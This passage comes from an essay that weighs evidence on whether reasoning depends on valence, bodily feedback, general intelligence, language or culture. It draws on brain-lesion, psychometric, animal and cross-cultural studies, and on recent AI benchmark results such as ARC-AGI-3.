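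Another possible explanation for the patients' mistakes is that they had trouble giving up a choice that had once paid off. Decks A and B look best at first, partly because deck B gives a long run of wins before its first $1,250 loss. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in a similar area could say that the rewards had been reversed but did not change what they did.

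It seems that people can know that one option has become worse and still not change their behaviour. But the patients still had valence, since they sweated normally after wins and losses. There is also little sign that the damage harmed their reasoning about abstract problems. EVR did well on such tests, and R.M., whose injury included the nearby orbitofrontal cortex, solved the card problems about precautions as well as other people did.

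### People with less feedback from the body

If good decisions depend on signals from the body, people who receive fewer of these signals should make worse ones. People with pure autonomic failure lose the nerves that produce automatic reactions such as sweating and a racing heart. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports that they did as well as healthy people on the gambling task, and at recognising facial expressions and working out what others were thinking. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients chose the good decks more often than the comparison group.

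Dunn and colleagues also describe a study by North and O'Carroll (2001), who found no deficit in people whose spinal cords had been severed at the neck. In another study, 20 people with damage to their peripheral nerves did slightly worse than healthy people, but by 2006 the results had appeared only in conference abstracts.

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that these patients still received signals through hormones or the facial muscles, or that they relied on the as-if loop. The second answer is less convincing for autonomic failure, because people with it have less grey matter than usual in two brain regions in the loop. Dunn and colleagues complain that almost any negative result can be explained away like this, which makes the hypothesis very hard to disprove.

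Heims, Martin and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure*, found cognitive problems in six of 14 patients, most often with speed, attention and the control of thought. They suspect that low blood pressure left the brain short of blood, although the lack of bodily arousal may have contributed. Still, studies of autonomic failure suggest that adults can choose and reason well with reduced feedback from the body. Because the condition begins in middle age, these studies, like those of balance disorders, don't show whether a child could learn what is good and bad without that feedback.

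### Keeping a thought or dropping it

The gambling task has only four options, whereas someone working on a hard problem could think of almost anything next. Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher, proposes in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* that a single brain signal determines which thoughts continue. If the signal is positive, the thought stays active and may lead to an action or a further thought. If it is negative, the brain replaces the thought with another, chosen partly at random. In one of his examples, someone doing algebra thinks of subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help and looks for other ideas.

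Byrnes calls this signal valence and distinguishes it from pleasure. A person who is cold may climb the stairs to fetch a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought of getting the sweater is motivating. He compares the mechanism to the way a bacterium swims, keeping its direction while things go well and otherwise turning at random. He guesses that human valence descends from a similar control signal in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago, which would mean that abstract thought depends on a mechanism that first steered animals through water.

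Byrnes's account is hard to test because of how he defines valence. He writes that "We do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should feel almost like a tautology. If someone keeps working on an equation she hates, he would say that some part of the thought, such as getting it over with, must be motivating. This definition makes it trivially true that people pursue only thoughts with positive valence. The testable claim is that a single brain signal determines which thoughts people pursue. He makes an exception for anxious thoughts, which persist although they are unpleasant, and attributes them to a separate mechanism of involuntary attention.

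Experiments on curiosity give some support to the idea that the brain values thoughts and actions in a common currency. Johnny King Lau and colleagues (2020) showed people videos of magic tricks and pictures of food. People could gamble for the chance to learn how the trick worked or to get the food, but if they lost they risked an electric shock. The more curious or hungry they were, the more willing they were to gamble. Brain scans showed that both kinds of decision involved activity in overlapping parts of the striatum, which responds to reward.

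Curiosity seems to affect memory as well as the choice of what to look into. Matthias Gruber and colleagues (2014) asked people trivia questions and made them wait several seconds for each answer. Participants later remembered more of the answers they had been curious about, and were also slightly better at recognising unrelated faces shown while they waited for those answers. However, neither experiment tested whether valence decided each step in a chain of reasoning.

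A person who had lost nearly all motivation would provide a more direct test. In 1983 Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who hardly spoke or moved after a stroke on the inner side of the frontal lobe. When she recovered, she said that her mind had been empty, and that she had been silent because she had nothing to say and nothing mattered. Byrnes's account would predict this, but the stroke could also have damaged her ability to start thoughts and actions, whatever their value.

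Milder loss of motivation seems to do less harm to reasoning on demand. *Apathy symptoms modulate motivational decision making on the Iowa gambling task* (2012) notes that people with apathy have trouble with the thinking and behaviour needed to pursue goals, yet standard cognitive tests do not reliably detect the problem. This is possibly partly because the examiner supplies the question, says what counts as an answer and decides when the test ends. Anyone willing to answer must still have some motivation, so these cases are not evidence that people can reason without valence. They suggest that finding a problem and staying with it takes more motivation than solving one set by someone else.

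### The feeling of being right

A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people immediately think that it costs 10p, and that answer feels right. If the ball cost 10p, the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together would cost £1.20.

Valerie Thompson and colleagues (2011) studied this feeling in four experiments with 300 people in all. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind to a reasoning problem, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, they spent longer on the problem and were more likely to change their minds. Answers that had come quickly felt more right. The feeling seems to help people decide when to stop thinking, but people can't reliably judge whether an answer is correct by how easily it comes to mind. The experiments did not change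 the feeling directly, so some underlying doubt may have both made an answer feel less right and led people to reconsider it.

Sudden insight is a stronger version of the same feeling. Amory Danek and Jennifer Wiley (2017) showed 70 people 37 magic tricks and asked them to work out how each was done. People described solutions that came with an "Aha!" as sudden, pleasant and certain. The "Aha!" was stronger for correct solutions than for wrong ones, so it was some evidence that a solution was correct, though wrong solutions sometimes produced it too.

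Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) showed that an insight about one thing can make another seem true. They gave 300 people statements in which one word was scrambled, such as "*ithlium* is the lightest of all metals". Solving the anagram gives no evidence about whether the statement is true. People still rated statements, including false ones, as truer when they had solved the anagram, especially when the solution came with an "Aha!"

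This is better evidence that feeling influences judgement, because the researchers produced the feeling themselves. It also shows that a feeling of insight does not guarantee a correct judgement. The student can check her answer by putting 5 back into the equation, which gives 15 + 5 = 20. The two sides match whether or not she is pleased, and a simple program could detect the match.

### Why motivation needs concepts

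An animal can learn from its senses that a snake is near, but not that the snake is bad. *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2005) builds on David Hume's argument that statements about what is cannot establish what ought to be. A man may attract his wife sexually but not his daughter. Since his value to each of them is not a physical property that the senses can detect, a learner that began with no values could not acquire any by finding patterns in what it sensed. Natural selection must therefore have supplied some initial values.

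They argue that evolution must have supplied some concepts too. A fear of snakes is useless unless the animal can recognise a snake. The animal also needs a way to represent how far the snake is from it or its young, and a rule that treats nearer snakes as worse. The built-in concept can be very sparse, perhaps a few cues of shape and movement, and experience can add the rest. For example, monkeys become more afraid of snakes when they see other monkeys react fearfully to them, but they do not learn to fear rabbits in the same way.

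The argument makes a convincing case that people need some initial values, but it does not establish how many. Tooby and colleagues think the number is large, again because different goals need different standards of success. But they also accept that people can learn to value new things that lead to what they already value, as money leads to food. A few innate values and a good ability to learn might therefore account for many of the values people have. The argument also does not show that people use concepts such as "snake" when they do algebra. The most relevant innate value on their list is that understanding is better than confusion, which would motivate people to reason about any subject.

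Tooby and colleagues go further and argue that values help set the standard for what counts as true. Suppose someone's path leads under a tree, and there is a one in a thousand chance that a leopard is in the tree. It makes sense to walk round the tree if an attack would be more than a thousand times as bad as the detour. The brain might therefore treat the leopard as present, even though it is almost certainly absent. If the same person were hunting leopards, they might not bother to look in that tree.

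The example shows why values should affect what people do, but not why they should affect what people believe. Someone who believes there is one chance in a thousand that the leopard is in the tree can use that belief to avoid the tree on a walk and to ignore the risk on a hunt. Someone who simply believes the leopard is there will waste time on a hunt. Evolution may still have mixed belief with value where an animal had to act fast or faced only one kind of decision. But as with the perception of amounts, a belief that serves many purposes is more useful if it is accurate.

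### Whether any reasoner needs valence

The strongest claim about valence is that no mind could reason without it. Valence here could mean a feeling or a value that a system computes and uses. Tooby and colleagues similarly distinguish the rich feelings of human experience from a much simpler scale on which the brain compares options. The scale has to measure how much better one option is than another, as well as rank them. Suppose a hunter values a deer at 10 and a rabbit at 6, and is sure to catch the rabbit. If he has a 50 per cent chance of catching the deer, its expected value is 5, so he should go for the rabbit. At 70 per cent, it is 7, so he should go for the deer. If he knew only that a deer is better than a rabbit, he could not tell when to switch.

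Byrnes also separates the signal that keeps or drops a thought from the copy of that signal that people can feel and imagine, and he holds that the original signal is what guides thinking. Carruthers argues in *On Valence* that valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal, rather than commanding more or less of an experience. If he is right, part of what valence contributes is information, which a machine could also use. Researchers have found representations of emotion in language models, but a system could compute with them whether or not it felt anything.

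To show that feeling itself is necessary for reasoning, researchers would have to remove the feeling without changing the value the brain computes for an idea, and find that reasoning failed. None of these experiments does that. Even Laukkonen's anagrams probably changed both the feeling and the value, because whatever makes a person feel an "Aha!" may also change how the brain values the idea.

Not all reasoning needs even a computed value. A program can solve 3x + 5 = 20 by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until the two sides match. It needs a test for success and a rule for stopping, but it never treats one number as more promising than another. If passing the test counted as "good", almost any program that checks a condition would have valence, and we would learn very little from being told that a program has it.

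Harder problems are different because of combinatorial explosion. Ten steps with ten possible moves at each give ten billion sequences, but a system that can judge which move is best at each step has to consider only a hundred moves. Its judgements have to be reasonably good, and it may miss the best sequence, but without some way to judge which moves are promising, it would soon run out of time on larger problems. Any reasoner with limited time therefore has strong practical reasons to compute values when it faces open-ended problems. A reasoner that chooses its own problems also needs some basis for preferring one question to another, which could be a number or, as it often is in people, a feeling of curiosity.

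## Test scores, brain networks, other species and other cultures

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 in children's school results and how well they could tell musical notes apart. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* calls this pattern one of the most replicated findings in psychological science. A general ability could explain it, but there are other possible explanations.

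### How psychologists derive g

The table shows the correlations between four of Spearman's six measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that one set of results predicted the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict the other.

| | Classics | English | Maths | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.51 |
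| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |
| Loading on g | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Factor analysis looks for a single hidden quantity that could account for all these correlations. Each subject's "loading" is its correlation with the hidden quantity. If two subjects have nothing else in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and music, that product is 0.96 × 0.65, or 0.62, and the actual correlation is 0.63. For English and maths, the product is 0.60 and the actual correlation is 0.64.

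Spearman called the hidden quantity g and took it to be general intelligence. In modern sets of tests, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores. Later researchers added narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, because scores on some tests are more closely related than g alone would predict.

### Why g might not be one thing

Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, soon pointed out that the same pattern could appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind consists of 1,000 small, unrelated elements, each stronger in some people than in others. A person's score on a test is the sum of the strengths of the elements the test uses. If classics uses 920 elements and music uses 420, both picked at random, they will share about 386. The expected correlation is 386 divided by the square root of 920 × 420, which is 0.62, the value g predicts.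 If English uses 645 elements and maths uses 563, Thomson's model also matches all of Spearman's other predictions, so we cannot tell from the correlations which of them was right.

Thomson argued that tests correlate because each one measures more than one thing. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that researchers have largely ignored this explanation, although it is hard to dismiss because nobody seems able to make a test that measures a single process.

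Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway updated Thomson's idea in 2016 with process overlap theory. They propose that each test item needs several mental processes. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes, and others, such as keeping attention on a goal, serve many kinds. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that in this theory no single process is needed for every item, so there is no general ability for g to measure. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that in this theory a test draws on the general processes more often than on the specific ones, which is why tests overlap most in the general processes.

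According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a strong process can make up for a weak one if both handle the same kind of material, but one general process cannot make up for another. For example, someone who has trouble picturing a rotated shape may solve the puzzle by comparing its corners, but being good at ignoring noise doesn't help someone who keeps forgetting what the puzzle asked for.

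According to this theory, there is no single general ability, but there are several general-purpose mechanisms, so the theory offers little support for massive modularity. A mind with only special-purpose mechanisms could still produce g if harmful mutations weakened many of them at once, as Kaufman suggests, or if most tests happened to require several of the same ones.

Test scores can also mislead us about mental mechanisms, because g describes differences between people, and a mechanism that worked equally well in everyone would contribute nothing to it. If all the cars in a race had identical engines and differed only in their tyres, the engines would explain none of the differences in speed, even though every car needs one to move. Two people might also reach the same score by different means. For this reason Geary (2025), in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*, thinks g may be only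 a summary of many differences between brains, from the wiring of large networks to the connections between single cells.

Researchers can use g to test predictions about particular tasks. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence evolved for novel problems and should make no difference to familiar ones. In a study Kaufman describes in Scientific American, he and his colleagues gave people 70 card-selection problems and a range of ability tests. People found rules about bargains and precautions easier than arbitrary rules, as Cosmides would expect. But people with higher g were more accurate on all three kinds of problem, which contradicts Kanazawa. If there is a special mechanism for detecting cheats, it does not fully explain how well people do. However, the problems were short written stories, so part of the link with g could come from reading them carefully.

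### The multiple-demand network

Researchers can look for general machinery more directly in the brain. The neuroscientist John Duncan gave the name "multiple-demand network" to a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. These tasks include tests of working memory, holding back a response and switching attention, according to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*. The network may help people pick out the step that matters at each moment. People with low fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, make more mistakes as a task gains rules. The extra rules can cause mistakes even when people know that those rules do not currently apply.

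Activity alone does not show that a task needs the network, so Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 people with brain damage. They used scans of healthy people to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to the multiple-demand network or to the language areas, and added up how much of each a patient had probably lost. They estimated patients' loss of fluid intelligence by comparing their scores on two puzzle tests with the scores expected from their age and performance on a reading test.

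| | Correlation with damage to the multiple-demand network | Correlation with damage to the language areas |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Verbal fluency (listing words that start with a given letter) | 0.17 | −0.28 |

A negative correlation means that people with more damage did worse. Patients with more damage to the network tended to have lower fluid intelligence, and those with more damage to the language areas tended to have lower verbal fluency. The other two correlations are not reliably different from zero. Differences in overall brain damage would not produce this pattern. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the differences between patients, so most of those differences come from other factors or measurement error.

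*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, a larger study, compared 227 patients with brain damage to 165 healthy people on a hard version of Raven's matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Only the patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and damage on the right had a larger effect. This supports the role of the frontal regions in Duncan's network but leaves that of the parietal regions in doubt.

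The network may also contribute to a wide range of laboratory tests without being as general in everyday life. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, note that loss of fluid intelligence predicts how badly patients do on several classic laboratory tests of mental control, but earlier work found that it did not predict their difficulties with a task closer to everyday life. The gap can be wide, as with Damasio's patient EVR, who passed the laboratory tests but mismanaged his affairs.

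### Reasoning after the loss of language

Many philosophers have held that people think in language. If so, the general-purpose mechanism might be language itself, which can express a thought about anything. Woolgar's results count against this, but the study left out people with obvious aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage), who could have provided the best test.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two such people in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. Both had lost much of the left side of the brain around the language areas, and could not reliably tell who had splashed whom in a sentence about a diver and a dolphin. The researchers showed them lists of numbers and asked for the rule that turned one list into another. If 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7, for example, the rule might be to copy the last number to the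 front. One patient, S.A., found 19 of 25 rules. The other, G.S., found 39 of 40 and drew diagrams to explain them. They did about as well as people without brain damage. On a test of visual patterns, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

Brain scans of healthy adults gave a similar result. The language areas responded strongly to sentences but only slightly to the search for a rule, and they were no more active for hard deductions than for easy ones. For example, given that large blocks are not yellow, it is easy to deduce that a large block is not yellow and harder to deduce that a yellow block is not large. But people had to read both kinds of problem, so the comparison would miss any help that language gave equally to both. Testing the patients on deduction could have settled this, but the researchers could not give them problems written in words.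 The patients instead took a pattern test, which mixes deduction with guessing at rules.

According to Scientific American, Evelina Fedorenko, who led this research with Kean and also worked with Woolgar, regards language and thought as separate processes in the brain. The evidence for this is now strong for reasoning in adults, and it fits the scans in which mathematicians' brain responses to mathematics hardly overlapped with their responses to language. But both patients had spoken normally for decades before their injuries, so their cases cannot show whether a child could learn to reason this way without language.

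The scans gave less support to the idea of a single network for reasoning. Searching for rules activated the multiple-demand network, but the hard deductions activated other frontal and parietal areas instead. A related preprint, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a set of frontal areas, separate from the multiple-demand network, that responds to deduction, rule-finding, pattern puzzles, multiplication and division. It suggests that these areas may be an adaptation found only in humans.

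If these areas are specialised, it is in an odd way for evolutionary psychology. They seem to work out what follows from what, whether the problem is about blocks or made-up words, rather than handle one ancestral problem such as catching a cheat. A mechanism like that would be general-purpose in the sense that matters here. Their response to division must reflect a recent use, as must other brain responses to written arithmetic.

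### General ability in animals

If general intelligence came from language or schooling, animals should lack it. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). In one study they drew on, Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including mazes and recognising odours. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the differences in their performance.

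Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) did something similar for 62 primate species, using published reports of tool use, deception, innovation, learning from others and getting at hidden food. One factor accounted for about 65 per cent of the differences between species. The figure for mice describes differences between individuals, so the two aren't comparable. Primate species with one of these abilities tend to have the others, which is some evidence against the idea that each ability evolved separately.

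Tests of individual apes have given less clear results. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) gave 106 chimpanzees 15 tasks, the scores did not reduce to a single factor. Spatial tasks formed one group, and the other physical tasks formed a second group with the social tasks.

Burkart and her colleagues accepted that a general factor in animals might not be intelligence. A bold mouse that explores a maze may do better on every test than a timid one that freezes in the corner, without being any cleverer. Several commentators on the review went further. David Shuker and colleagues objected, as Thomson had, that it confused a statistical pattern in behaviour with how minds work. Franck Ramus argued that general intelligence needs no evolutionary explanation of its own, because a general factor will follow if natural selection favours memory, attention and perception separately and most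 tasks need all three.

These objections are fair, and the mouse results do not show a general-purpose mechanism. But they do show that a general factor can arise without language or culture, so finding one in humans is not evidence of anything unique to humans.

### Human brains and ape brains

The hominin brain has tripled in size over the past four million years. Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, asked whether the result is an unusual kind of brain or just a large one. She dissolves brain tissue into a uniform soup and counts the cell nuclei in a sample. Rodent species with more nerve cells also have bigger ones, so a brain with ten times as many weighs about 35 times as much. In primates the cells stay about the same size, so a brain with ten times as many weighs only about 11 times as much. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, close to what one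 would expect of a primate brain of its weight. About 16 billion of them are in the cortex, roughly three times as many as in the cortex of an elephant, whose brain is much heavier.

By these cell counts, a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. That fits the idea that a general learning system became more powerful as it grew, and makes it less likely that human intelligence needed many new mechanisms. But cell counts don't show how the cells connect, and a modest change in wiring could matter a great deal.

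Researchers disagree about why the human brain grew. Chiappe and MacDonald point to unpredictable climate. Geary answers that other primates in the same parts of Africa did not evolve comparably larger brains, and cites an analysis that found little relation between climate and hominin brain size. He thinks people drove the change by competing with one another. In his account, better tools and cooking provided more food, the population grew until food ran short, and those who could invent new tools or new ways of organising a group survived the crash. His evidence that such cycles happen comes largely from farming societies and empires, which arose long after the brain had reached its present size, so it does not show that the cycles happened while the brain was growing.

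Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right and the orangutans got 59 per cent. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got 74 per cent right and the apes got between 33 and 36 per cent.

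If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have scored higher on every test. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills later give children access to their culture's knowledge of the physical world. Part of the social gap might exist because a human gave the tests, so only the chimpanzees had to understand a member of another species. The equal physical scores also come from a single age, when children's brains still have years to develop, so a general advantage could appear later.

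### What people learn from each other

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground into flour. Burke and Wills also made nardoo flour and ate plenty of it, but they grew weaker and died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they had not followed all the steps that make it safe. Their companion John King lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

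The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells the story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that people are not individually clever enough to survive as hunter-gatherers. They depend on cumulative culture, the knowledge that builds up as each generation copies the last and occasionally adds an improvement. Nobody needs to know why a step works, and people who skip steps that seem pointless may poison themselves. Henrich would explain the !Kung hunters' beetle poison the same way, while Cosmides and Tooby cite it as a product of improvisational intelligence. Both accounts may be partly right. Copying preserves a good method, but somebody has to come across it first, and it helps if people can tell that it is good.

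The psychologist Cecilia Heyes believes culture supplies ways of thinking as well as things to think about. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that children learn to imitate and to work out what others are thinking from the people around them, much as they learn to read. On her view, culture builds human ways of thinking from a genetic starting point: a friendlier temperament than other apes have, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a more powerful general ability to learn and remember.

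Evidence from deaf people in Nicaragua gives some support to the idea that people learn to understand minds partly from others. They began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s, and its first users had few signs for thinking and knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that these signers, by then adults, were worse than younger ones at predicting what a person with a false belief would do. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better. Many autistic people have difficulty understanding other minds, and autism runs strongly in families. This is weak evidence for an inherited mechanism, because dyslexia also runs strongly in families and humans did not evolve to read.

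Number is the clearest case of a concept that depends on culture. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian lowlands, vary widely in how high they can count. Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, asked 30 Tsimane' adults to match the number of objects in a row. People matched exactly up to about the highest number they could count to, and only approximately beyond it. Earlier studies had compared peoples with and without number words, who also differ in many other ways, whereas these adults shared a language and a way of life.

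Piantadosi also took part in the study of people with aphasia, which suggests that people who have lost most of their language can still work out rules about numbers. The other result suggests that people need words for exact numbers. Both can be true if words help people acquire a concept that they can then use without the language areas. Some number words may also survive an injury that destroys grammar.

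A brain that can use such tools is just as necessary. Ai, a chimpanzee in Japan, learned to match numerals to quantities up to nine, but each new numeral took her about as long as the one before. Children also take many months to learn "one", "two" and "three". Then most of them realise that each further word in the list means one more, and they learn the remaining numbers quickly. Ai never made that step, despite years of human teaching. So human generality seems to come from both the brain and culture, and it makes little sense to ask how much is due to each, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a field's area is due to its length and how much to its width.

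This weakens Hassabis's argument from modern science and the 747. No single brain could have produced either, and for most of the time that people have had brains like ours, no group of people did. An individual contributes the ability to learn part of what others have worked out, in almost any field, and sometimes to add to it.

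## Reasoning by AI systems that have no evolved senses

Like humans, large language models learn from what people have worked out, but they have no body, no balance organs and no evolved feelings. If such a system reasons well, then probably not every reasoner needs these things.

The main objection is that people with all three faculties wrote the text that models learn from. A model could pick up the idea of weighing from sentences about weighing evidence, without ever having lifted anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the underlying difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where words are defined only by other words. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round this problem without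 solving it, because human writers have already connected the words to the world. *Language writ large* suggests that constraints within human language may also account for some of the models' apparent depth.

A model might inherit finished answers from human text, in which case it should fail on new problems. Or it might inherit only concepts and do its own reasoning with them. In the second case it would still be reasoning without the evolved faculties, much as the blind mathematician Nicholas Saunderson lectured on lenses using what sighted people had discovered about light. Someone who thinks the faculties are necessary could reply that somebody must have had them first to develop the concepts, but no system that learns from human text can test that claim.

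### Research mathematics and unfamiliar games

The best systems now do very well on new problems. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and its hardest group, Tier 4, is research-level. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on Tier 4. The best model scored about 5 per cent in July 2025, when the research organisation Epoch AI introduced the tier. Epoch has since corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the two figures come from different versions, but the rise is far too large for the corrections to explain. A correct final answer does not prove that every step towards it was sound, but AI systems have also produced new proofs that people can check.

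Games that nobody has described are a better test of the objection than mathematics, which people have written a great deal about. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents 135 such games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. The player must discover both the rules and the aim by trying things. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

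The score for each level divides the number of actions a typical successful player took by the number the system took, and squares the result. If the player took 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. A system gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish.

| Player | Games | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release | Semi-private | Official | 0.5% |
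| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Keeps its reasoning | 38.3% |
| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | Public | – | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what the set-up lets a model remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in the official set-up GPT-5.6 Sol lost its hidden reasoning after every move and, in long games, the oldest part of its record. Its score nearly tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar difference for Astra between the Standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and the Provider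 Adapter, which also preserves its hidden reasoning.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the set-ups were different. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Astra's 99.9 per cent is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A player with H.M.'s amnesia would also have had to rely on notes.

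The statement that people can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The average tester did much worse than that suggests. OpenAI puts the average tester at 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones. When Astra kept its hidden reasoning, it took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that this makes Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

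People playing the games see coloured shapes that move about, whereas the models receive each picture as text. Astra planned changes to the moving parts of one game by writing itself notes in a sort of algebra, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". If the notes reflect how it solved the games, a reasoner can manipulate symbols to handle problems that people treat as spatial.

These results make it unlikely that the best models only repeat answers. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models inherit their concepts from human writing, which is full of objects, obstacles and goals. Developers can also train models on large numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 once used the colour numbering of the earlier ARC tests in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the tests nor the numbers. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different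 from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder.

### What ARC-AGI assumes about people

Every test assumes some knowledge. Chollet's first ARC test assumes knowledge that humans have early in life, which he listed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* and took from the theory of core knowledge. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed in this theory that human thought builds on early systems for objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social life.

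ARC-AGI-3 also assumes some simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing. It excludes letters, numerals and conventions such as green for "go".

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes core knowledge as knowledge that all humans share and typically acquire before the age of four. Knowledge can fit this description without being innate. Even so, the description may be too strong for number, because Tsimane' adults vary so much in their grasp of exact numbers.

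The tests measure generality from a human starting point because they rely on what people find natural. A mind that found quite different patterns natural might fail them and still be general. Astra, however, is a language model that began training with no concept of an object, so it must have learned whatever concept it uses during training. Its success suggests that a general learning method can produce core knowledge, given enough data. It doesn't show that babies acquire this knowledge the same way, since they have far less to learn from.

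In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained a network to predict missing parts of videos, without using any text. Its predictions were less accurate when an object vanished or passed through a solid barrier than when events were physically possible. Infants similarly look longer at impossible events. Even a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance at telling possible events from impossible ones. People's choices about what to film and where to point the camera may still have shaped what the network learned, but it could not have learned the idea of a solid object from human language.

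### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, have often been hard for machines, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, have been easy. Goldfeder and colleagues offer it as evidence that humans are specialised. They argue that people's most innate abilities are those that mattered most for survival, which are not always the simplest. Walking feels easier than chess because evolution has shaped movement for hundreds of millions of years and has had almost no time to shape chess ability.

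The explanation is plausible for people, but the machines' difficulties may have another cause. The internet holds an enormous amount of written argument and very few records of the forces in a hand as it ties a shoelace. A language model may be better at law than at tying shoelaces simply because it has had more data about law to learn from.

Recent tests of sight and physical intuition have found the same contrast. BabyVision, a test from early 2026, has 388 visual questions that require little knowledge, such as tracing a line through a tangle. When it came out, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got about 50 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for adults. *VISTA* (2026) reports that 16 adults with university degrees got 95.0 per cent right on the mazes and 89.5 per cent on the tangled lines. In IntPhys 2, a test from 2025, models had to tell possible events from impossible ones in videos.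 People were almost always right, while most models did little better than guessing.

Newer models may do much better, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests. But the older results are still informative because the best models of early 2026 could already solve olympiad mathematics problems. If advanced mathematics depended on the faculty people use to trace a line through a tangle, a machine without that faculty should have been bad at mathematics too. Someone who believes in this dependence could answer that the models reasoned soundly about space but had trouble reading the pictures. That would defend the claim that mathematics needs some representation of space, but not the claim that this representation must develop from seeing and moving.

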